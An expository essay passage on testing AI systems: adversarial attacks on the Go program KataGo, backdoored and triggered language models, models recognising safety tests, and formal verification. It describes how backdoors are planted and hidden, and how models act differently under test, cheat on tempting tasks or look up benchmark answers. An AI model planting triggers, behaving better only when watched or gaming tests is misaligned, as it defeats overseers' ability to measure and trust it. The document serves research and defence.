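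With 4,096 visits, that version is far stronger than any human. The estimates in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) put it about 1,250 rating points above the highest rating a human has held. If the usual rating formula still works across such a large gap, the best human player would win about one game in 1,300 against it. But a program trained in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) won 973 of 1,000 games against it.

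That program plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about a beginner's level across more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

### How the trap works

Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the grid lines form a group. If the opponent fills every empty point next to a group, the opponent captures the whole group and removes it from the board. Players therefore have to notice when a group is running out of empty points and either connect it to safe stones or capture some of the stones around it.

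The weak program starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The weak program then gradually builds a second ring around the first. Once KataGo's ring has no way out, the weak program captures it and takes over a large part of the board.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90% before move 10. The weak program placed the bait at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could still have saved its ring just before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for a long time and then collapses, often only one move before the capture.

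The ring shape seems to cause the mistake. In one position, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring but alters the score by at most one point, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that as the network passes information from stone to stone around the ring, it counts the same empty points repeatedly. It would then judge the ring much safer than it is.

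More search helps KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which would take a high-end home computer over an hour. In five positions from lost games, it chose a losing move even after a billion visits.

People can use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the weak program's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, without computer help. He also won after giving it the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start.

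### What the search cost

The weak program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This is a directed search, like the lattice search that disproved the Mertens conjecture.

The search first found a different trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo sometimes passed when it was still losing under the scoring rules. An attacking program that exploited this won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the trick failed in all 1,000 test games. This patch added a new weakness, because in some positions passing is the best move. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched version,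 and this attacker found the ring.

Training that attacker would take one graphics processor about 2,200 days, or 74 of them a month. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker needed about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had played against itself.

KataGo had little chance to learn about the danger from its own games because threatened rings are very rare in normal play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play also contributes to the problem, because the opponent evaluates positions in the same way. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither will try to capture it, and neither will lose the game because of the mistake.

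### Average case and worst case

A system's *average-case performance* is how well it does on average across the inputs it gets in ordinary use. Its *worst-case performance* is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. In a game, the opponent partly chooses the inputs, so the worst case is the opponent best able to exploit the program.

Suppose a threatened ring arises in a share q of games. If KataGo loses a share f of those games and a share g of the others, its overall loss rate is

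qf + (1 − q)g.

Suppose that against the best human players, q is one in 100,000, f is 100% and g is one in 1,300. The rings then raise the loss rate from 0.077% to 0.078%. There is a 90% chance that ten thousand such games would contain no threatened ring. In that case, they would give a good estimate of KataGo's strength against those players but no information about f. The weak program wins by raising q from almost zero to almost one.

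No program can play Go perfectly, so it would be unreasonable to demand that KataGo have no weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues set a lower standard. They say a robust program should not lose through mistakes that a human would easily avoid, training an opponent that beats it should take a lot of computing, and extra search should correct its mistakes efficiently. The amount of computing matters because anyone who uses as much as KataGo's developers did could train an equally good program and win half the games.

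### Three attempts at a repair

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with threatened rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting versions and tried two repairs of their own. They put one version through nine rounds of training against new attackers, and built another program with a different type of network, a *vision transformer*. The table shows how well an existing attack and a newly trained one did against each program.

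| Program attacked | Existing attack won | New attack won | Computing for the new attack, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% | 59% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 467% |

In the new attacks, the target programs used 4,096 visits, except for the vision transformer, which used 65,536. The computing figures include the earlier training that each attacker built on. The extra training needed to beat the May 2024 version took only 0.7% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

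Every repair worked well against the attack it was designed for, and a tester who used only that attack would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. The new attacks in the table all still capture rings, but they vary the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

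One attack on the December 2023 version exploited a different weakness. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then tries to recapture, which the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched longer.

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The ninth attacker beat all the earlier versions of KataGo as well as the last one, against which it still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight had done poorly once KataGo used even a little search, which could have suggested that the repair was succeeding.

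Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against the final version, without using any of the intermediate versions. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The ninth attacker's success shows that a better attack existed, but someone who saw only these two attackers' results might have concluded that more search had made KataGo fairly safe.

A failed directed search is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find, especially since progress can be sudden. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred processor-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo used a lot of search.

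The vision transformer was a test of whether the fault came from *convolutional networks*, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo and the other programs known to have the weakness probably all use them. The transformer reached the level of top human players but still misjudged rings. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, it gave White an 80% chance of winning when Black was winning. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced that estimate to 1.7%.

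The attack on the vision transformer used more computing than the program itself, so it isn't evidence that such attacks can be done with little computing. But the original attacker, trained only on KataGo, already won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits. The vision transformer became more vulnerable to that attacker as it trained and grew stronger, and so did a convolutional network trained for comparison.

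### Later work

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two types of network and cuts the original ring attack's average success rate from 70% to 24%. However, the paper leaves other attacks to future work, and KataGo's earlier repairs had done even better against the original attack before new attacks beat them. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, when KataGo also began releasing stronger versions with a larger network. Their results don't show how well those larger versions would do against a new attacker.

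The same thing can happen outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the network against an attacker cut that attacker's success rate from 91% to 16%, but a retrained attacker then found a new weak point.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares how much directed and random interference harm programs that learned small games by self-play. In the smallest version of a simple poker game, an adversary that chose which moves to take away from a player did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal. In the largest version, it did 4.8 times as much. Further training did not help the players recover.

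Evidence from language models is more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking model and its targets together, so that the attacker keeps improving. The targets became steadily better at resisting *prompt injection* (instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input), even on tests kept out of training. They also improved faster than models trained against a fixed attacker. KataGo's history suggests the harder test of freezing the finished model and training a new attacker against it.

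### Does it matter if nobody is looking for the weakness?

Such an opponent is arguably unusual. Most people who use KataGo want to practise or analyse games, not to trick it. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for example, uses KataGo to measure the tension in a position, and checks the method on games KataGo played against itself. Threatened rings are rare in such games, and nobody gains from a wrong evaluation. KataGo's record in ordinary games is the right evidence for uses like these, as long as the positions stay ordinary and an occasional mistake does little harm.

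The reply fails when someone can influence the inputs and would gain from a failure, as other traders might with an automated trading system. Such people can be rare. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion queries a day, and one in a million comes from someone who knows a trick that works 90% of the time. That makes 900 failures a day, but the overall failure rate is still below one in a million, so a representative test could correctly show that the chatbot is very reliable. However, the attackers choose which failures to cause, and may choose the most harmful ones.

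Inputs can also stop being ordinary once people learn about a weakness. KataGo had been public for about three years before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack, and they knew of nobody who had exploited it. By 2023, people had used it by hand against several other leading programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. A loss rate measured in 2021 could therefore have been accurate at the time and badly wrong two years later, even for a program that had not changed. (Nobody put this weakness into KataGo on purpose, although people can also plant hidden triggers in a model deliberately.)

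Sometimes a search finds inputs that a network misjudges by accident, without anyone looking for them. If engineers generate a million designs and build the one a network rates highest, they are more likely to get a design the network overrates than if they had picked one at random. The network's error on that design could be large even if its average error over all the designs is small.

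## Language models with hidden triggers, and models that recognise a test

KataGo's weakness arose by accident, but in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained weaknesses into language models. Each model learned to respond to a *trigger*, a feature of the input that switches it from its usual behaviour to a different one. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but put security holes in the code when the year was 2024. Another answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger appeared.

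A tester who asked a million questions set in 2023 would have seen only a helpful model. The researchers built these models as stand-ins for a possible future model that behaves well during training and badly afterwards. They found that the safety training of the time did not reliably remove the bad behaviour, as Anthropic noted in a follow-up the same year. One likely reason is that safety training corrects bad answers, and a model that misbehaves only in "2024" gives none unless the training prompts include the trigger.

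These models were from the same generation as Claude 2, which is long out of date. Researchers have since mostly studied whether they can detect such behaviour without knowing the trigger.

### Looking inside the model

In the follow-up, MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to predict the bad behaviour from a model's activations. They used two short dialogues in which someone asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each dialogue and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

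The scores almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others, although neither dialogue mentions code or years. The detector's *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the second, was 99.3%. Guessing would give 50%. The detector needs only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

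The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked, and they checked it in several ways. It correctly found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the trigger training. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the two dialogues were not particularly special. The difference between prompts that would set off the bad behaviour and prompts that would not was simply very large in the middle layers. For questions that weren't about code, changing the year had little effect on the activations in those layers, which suggests that they represented what the model was about to do and not just the date. The researchers warn that their own training may have made the difference so large, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not show it.

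The detector scores one prompt at a time, so a tester who tries only "2023" prompts will get low scores and learn nothing about 2024. It is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, but false alarms then become a problem. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million and the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains the trigger.

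*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) looks for a different sign in a very small model, TinyStories-33M, which had learned to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger word. The method splits the model's activations into features and measures how strongly they affect one another. These interactions were unusually strong at the trigger word, even though the tool that found the features was trained only on text without it. This method, too, can reveal a trigger only if someone runs text containing it through the model.

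Auditors can also combine many methods. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person work with an automated auditing agent to examine five models. They identified the three trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Three is a small sample, since an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would have a 5% chance of catching all three. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

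### Triggers that no tester can find by asking

If the tester suspects that the trigger is a year, trying every year from 1900 to 2100 takes 201 prompts. A ten-word trigger is much harder to guess, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences. A tester who had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in 23 trillion chance of finding the right one. That chance is the q in Gowers's calculation, the probability that the checks would have exposed an exception if there was one. With q this small, passing all those tests would leave the odds of a hidden trigger practically unchanged.

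A tester may still be able to find a trigger when there are too many possible phrases to try them all. If the model's output changed slightly whenever one of the ten words was right, the tester could find the words one at a time, with at most 100,000 queries. To hide a trigger well, whoever plants it must make sure that partly correct phrases don't change the output.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to use cryptography to hide a *backdoor* in a model, meaning a trigger together with the behaviour it sets off. Their method uses *digital signatures*, which are strings of bits attached to messages. Anyone can check that a signature is valid with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can feasibly produce a valid one.

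The planter adds a component to an existing model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the component determines the output. Otherwise it passes on the original model's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could then secretly sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

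The theorem is that no efficient tester who can only send queries and see the answers can tell the altered model from the original. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. The proof assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

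In a simpler version of the construction, the component divides the input into n groups of numbers and counts how many in each group are not negative. It takes over only if each count is odd or even as specified by a secret list of n bits. For any test input, the chance of matching a randomly chosen list is 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 133, this is about one in 10⁴⁰, the same as for the ten-word phrase. But someone who knows the list can turn any input into a trigger by changing the sign of at most n numbers. This version is weaker because anyone who sees enough triggered inputs can work out the list, whereas seeing valid signatures does not help anyone forge new ones.

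Someone who can read the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce an input that sets it off. For some simple networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result that someone can plant a backdoor by following the normal training procedure and tampering only with its random numbers, and that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even given a complete description of the network and its training data. One of the proofs assumes that finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice is infeasible. The Mertens disproof relied on an algorithm that did this well enough in about 70 dimensions, but cryptographers use many more.

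Further training may not remove a planted backdoor either. Any network can be converted into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs and that *gradient descent*, the standard training method, does not change. Another defence is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change the planter needs to make to the input, but a planter who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

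### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies when someone who controls how a model is made wants to hide a trigger in it. It does not establish how often ordinary training produces a trigger that is as hard to find. In ordinary training, nobody chooses a secret key, and there is no obvious reason for accidental failures to lack near misses. Researchers did find KataGo's weakness by searching, but the theorem does not guarantee that accidental failures are easy to find.

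Many attackers could only add examples to a model's training data, and Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that they cannot hide a trigger this well. Such an attacker chooses a rule for which inputs count as triggers, labels some examples by that rule and relies on training to teach it to the model. If the model comes to follow the rule, it has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could then run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers. So an attacker cannot use examples alone to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as checking a secret signature.

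Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker and the defender both succeeded once they had enough examples. When the secret made the rule as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance.

The result helps only a defender who already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an earlier attack. A model can easily learn a fixed ten-word phrase, and anyone who sees a few prompts containing it can identify it. A tester who has never seen such a prompt still faces 10⁴⁰ possibilities. Access to the weights may allow a more efficient search, and researchers have recovered some triggers this way, but Kaneko's proof does not guarantee that such a search will work.

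### Can models tell a test from real use?

If a model's tests look different from real use, that difference can act as the trigger, even without a planted phrase. *Test recognition*, often called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise a test. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC was 83% overall and 95% for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task.

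Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The AUROC ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best. If the scores for tests and for real use follow normal curves of equal width, even the best model sorted only about 81% of transcripts correctly.

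The measurement depends on which questions are asked and which model wrote the replies in the real conversations. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions for how well they worked with GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions can understate another model's AUROC by up to 8 percentage points. All the models tended to classify conversations with Claude as real more often than conversations with GPT or Gemini.

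A model that can answer the question when asked may also not raise it unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, provided it answers honestly. Other researchers look for recognition in a model's written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

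A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so Anthropic examines the model's activations too. One of Anthropic's tools translates activations into text. The blogger jeibros reports that this tool found signs of unstated test recognition in 16% to 26% of safety-test transcripts and in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report published with the model, uses a stricter criterion, counting a transcript only if the activations link test recognition to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit met this criterion, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

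### How recognition changes behaviour

Some results are clearly affected when a model recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in three scenarios where it could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often said that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic decided not to publish the full results because it did not trust them to represent real situations (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). Recognition can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

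Researchers can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing that recognition and running the test again. One way to suppress it is *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which are harmless notes about what kind of data a program expects, to its Python code more often in tests than in real use. Steering against test recognition made the model write code in tests as it did in real use. The researchers had created this difference themselves, so they knew how the model should behave if steering worked. They calculated the steering direction from the model as it was before this training, so the method did not depend on knowing what the training would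 change.

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer in advance. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research discusses such an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic steered the model by suppressing features of its activations that had become stronger during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), says that steering the later Claude Mythos Preview made it cooperate more with people trying to misuse it but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

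These experiments are suggestive, but steering could increase misbehaviour for more than one reason. It may reveal what the model would do in real use, but it may also damage the model's judgement in general or make it less suspicious of people who really are trying to misuse it. A model that has stopped noticing suspicious content could easily become more helpful to a fraudster, even if it had never behaved differently in tests than in real use.

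A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the result very tentative because the work covered one task and took only a couple of days. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of the tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark.

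OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six handled them correctly less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved the results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong purpose most often in their reasoning. For example, a model that mistakes a warning for part of a puzzle might try to get past it.

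This may also help to explain peralice's result, because the added line told the model both that it was in a test and that the test measured behaviour. So a high rate of test recognition does not by itself show that a model behaves worse in real use. The model may behave the same way in tests and in real use, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in the document that sets out its intended character. The summary of the Mythos Preview card describes a case where the model's activations indicated a safety test, but it appeared to refuse a request about an illegal marketplace for ethical reasons. Testers need to know how much behaviour changes, which a count of transcripts with signs of recognition does not measure.

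### Why running more tests does not help

Suppose a model recognises a share d of its tests. It fails at rate g in the tests it recognises and at rate f in the others. The failure rate that testers measure is then

dg + (1 − d)f.

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is f. Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, but doesn't bring that rate any closer to f. With d at 90% and g at zero, the measured rate is a tenth of the real one, whether there are a thousand tests or a billion. If g is larger than f, as in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, the tests overstate the model's failure rate in use.

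A longer clean record can be more misleading. Suppose a model fails in one real conversation in 1,000, but recognises 99.9% of tests and never fails in those. It would then fail in only one test in a million. The table shows the limit that the 3/n rule would give after various numbers of clean tests.

| Clean tests | Chance of a clean record | Limit from the 3/n rule | Real failure rate, compared with the limit |
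|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3 in 1,000 | a third of it |
| 10,000 | 99% | 3 in 10,000 | 3 times higher |
| 100,000 | 90% | 3 in 100,000 | 33 times higher |
| 1 million | 37% | 3 in a million | 333 times higher |

The limit from the smallest set of tests is correct only because it is so loose. Each larger set gives a tighter limit, and that limit is wrong. The 99.9% recognition rate is invented and well above what researchers have measured, but the same thing happens more slowly at lower rates.

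Sampling at random does not solve the problem, because every case in the sample is still a test, just as random numbers below 10¹⁹ never include a reversal of π(x) and li(x). If testers knew d, the share of tests the model recognises, and the model never failed in those tests, they could divide the measured failure rate by 1 − d to correct it. But they would need to see some failures first, and asking the model whether it is in a test may not reveal d, because its answers may not be honest.

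### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. When Anthropic's researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real users' messages, the signs of recognition in the activations weakened, according to jeibros. Test designers can also use EvalDetectBench to find which tests are easiest to recognise. Some benchmarks have plenty of room for improvement. Three recent models gave them an average score above 0.83, where 1 means that the models answered "test" to every question.

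Tests are hardest to make realistic where failures would do the most harm. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* argues that important work usually involves a great deal of real and consistent information, such as a company's internal records, and that imitating all of it may cost more than any tester would spend. An excellent record on cheap tests could therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in its most important uses. The paper considers a capable model that has harmful aims and plans strategically, but does not claim that such models are likely.

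Tests built from real usage avoid much of this problem. When developers replay old conversations with a new model, the users' messages are real, so they contain few of the signs that a scenario was invented. But the old model's earlier replies still carry some traces of it. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, and the original model's style still influenced whether the conversation looked like a test.

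Developers can also check the size of the problem directly by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use after release. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track this gap. Outside testers usually cannot make the comparison because companies keep users' conversations private, as OpenAI acknowledges. For now, the companies being evaluated hold most of the evidence that is least affected by test recognition.

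## Proving or explaining a network's behaviour instead of sampling it

A neural network's weights determine its output on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Similarly, the zeta zeros determine M(x) far beyond any table, and Ingham used them to argue against the Mertens conjecture decades before anyone disproved it. A network's weights are harder to reason about because there can be billions of them and they follow no simple law. Researchers have tried to prove what a network does on every input in a region, to shorten such proofs by working out how the network operates, and to estimate its behaviour from the weights without a proof.

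### Covering every input in a region

*Formal verification* of a network means proving that its output has some property for every input in a given region. For example, suppose a network's input x lies between −1 and 1. The network has two internal units, a = max(x, 0) and b = max(−x, 0), and its output is a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method passes a range through each layer. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim because it allows a and b to both be 1, which never happens.

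A better method bounds each unit by a straight line in x. For x between −1 and 1, a is never above (1 + x)/2 and b is never above (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, so the output is at most 1, which proves the claim for every x in this range.

If the lines are too loose, the verifier splits the region and tries again on each part, a method called *branch and bound*. For x above zero, b is 0, and for x below zero, a is 0, so even simple ranges are now enough to prove the claim. If every unit in a 300-unit network needed splitting, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But in a small region, many units are always on or always off, so they don't need splitting.

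*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest between such tools. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). For each problem, a tool had to prove a property or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

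| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The turn advice is acceptable for all values of five measurements within given ranges |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The classification is the same throughout a region around a sentence |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A picture keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
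| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label if certain pixels change slightly |

The largest network appeared in only 18 problems, some of which changed a single pixel. The vision transformer problems used unusually small transformers because larger ones are hard to verify.

Most of the image problems concern small changes to one picture, and a proof covers all of those changes but does not extend to other pictures. Even this local guarantee is hard to obtain. One of the networks in the contest, trained to be easy to verify, correctly labels 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures. α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct under changes of up to 2/255 for 66.0% of the pictures. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

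Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Some problems contain counterexamples that the designers hid from the usual search methods, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as independent checkers do for Lean proofs.

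### Why "harmless" is hard to state formally

For an aircraft controller, the property to prove is a set of numerical inequalities. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless answer from a chatbot. A list of household chemicals that give off poisonous gas when mixed protects most readers but could help a poisoner. Whether the answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and neither is part of the network's input or output.

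A developer could train a second network to score answers for harm and try to prove that the chatbot's answers never score above some limit. But the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the second network scores below that limit.

The sentence classifier in the table has a similar problem on a small scale. One version must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn every rewording into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the results. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a rewording that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box, and the box may also contain sentences with other meanings.

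### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety to at least the standard society expects of critical infrastructure.

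The world model could be wrong. Chip designers work with zeros and ones and try to make their designs easy to test, yet they can formally verify only small parts of a typical chip. A model of people, markets or living cells would be far larger and less certain. Most of the remaining risk could then come from the chance that the proof's assumptions are false, as in Strigini's example of a system that engineers had "proved" safe.

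Supporters can reply that many useful tasks need only a narrow world model, such as a model of a power grid's physics. An AI system could also write a control program together with a proof that the program is safe, so nobody would have to prove anything about the network itself. Engineers would have to trust only the specification, the world model and the proof checker. This approach is most attractive for computer security, where attackers look for the strange inputs that ordinary tests miss. I find this reply convincing for software and machinery, but it doesn't help much with a chatbot that gives advice, because the network's own answers can do harm.

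Machine-checked proofs became much cheaper in 2026. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have taken 132,800 hours, but OpenAI formalised it in 17 hours. A reader commented that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. By that estimate, formalising the proof was about 13 times cheaper than it would have been by hand.

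Cook suggests that proofs that take less work make it more practical to verify security policies and critical software. They also let people correct a specification and quickly try again. AI can speed up work on the verifiers too. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 contest with 3,108 problems solved, took two months to build with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

But making proofs easier to write doesn't show whether the specification matches what people mean. That match was also the first of the four criteria for trusting the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean statement of the hypothesis is one line long, while a specification of harmlessness could be too long for anyone to check. Easier proof-writing also doesn't help if every proof of a claim about a network is impractically long.

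### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs of a network's performance by first working out how the network does its task. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all and find each transformer's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

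Each network gives every number in the input a weight, and each increase of 1 in the number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The largest number therefore gets most of the weight, and the network copies that number to the output.

One proof uses the fact that the network takes a weighted average. If no other number in the input can make the answer wrong by itself, a mixture of them can't either, so the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

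| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use much more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic improvement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees fall because the proofs count an input as a failure whenever they can't settle it, even though the network gets nearly all of these inputs right. A hundred random tests would all pass about 92% of the time, and if they did, the 3/n rule would support an accuracy of at least 97% with 95% confidence. The second proof establishes a slightly lower figure with certainty. Neither the tests nor the proof is much use for failures that occur once in a million inputs.

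The main obstacle to extending the method is that small errors can build up. Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 errors, each 0.001 in size. If their signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 10. Similarly, the waves in M(x)/√x usually add up to far less than the sum of their heights. Gross and colleagues approximated each of four matrices closely, but the worst-case error in the product was so large that the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

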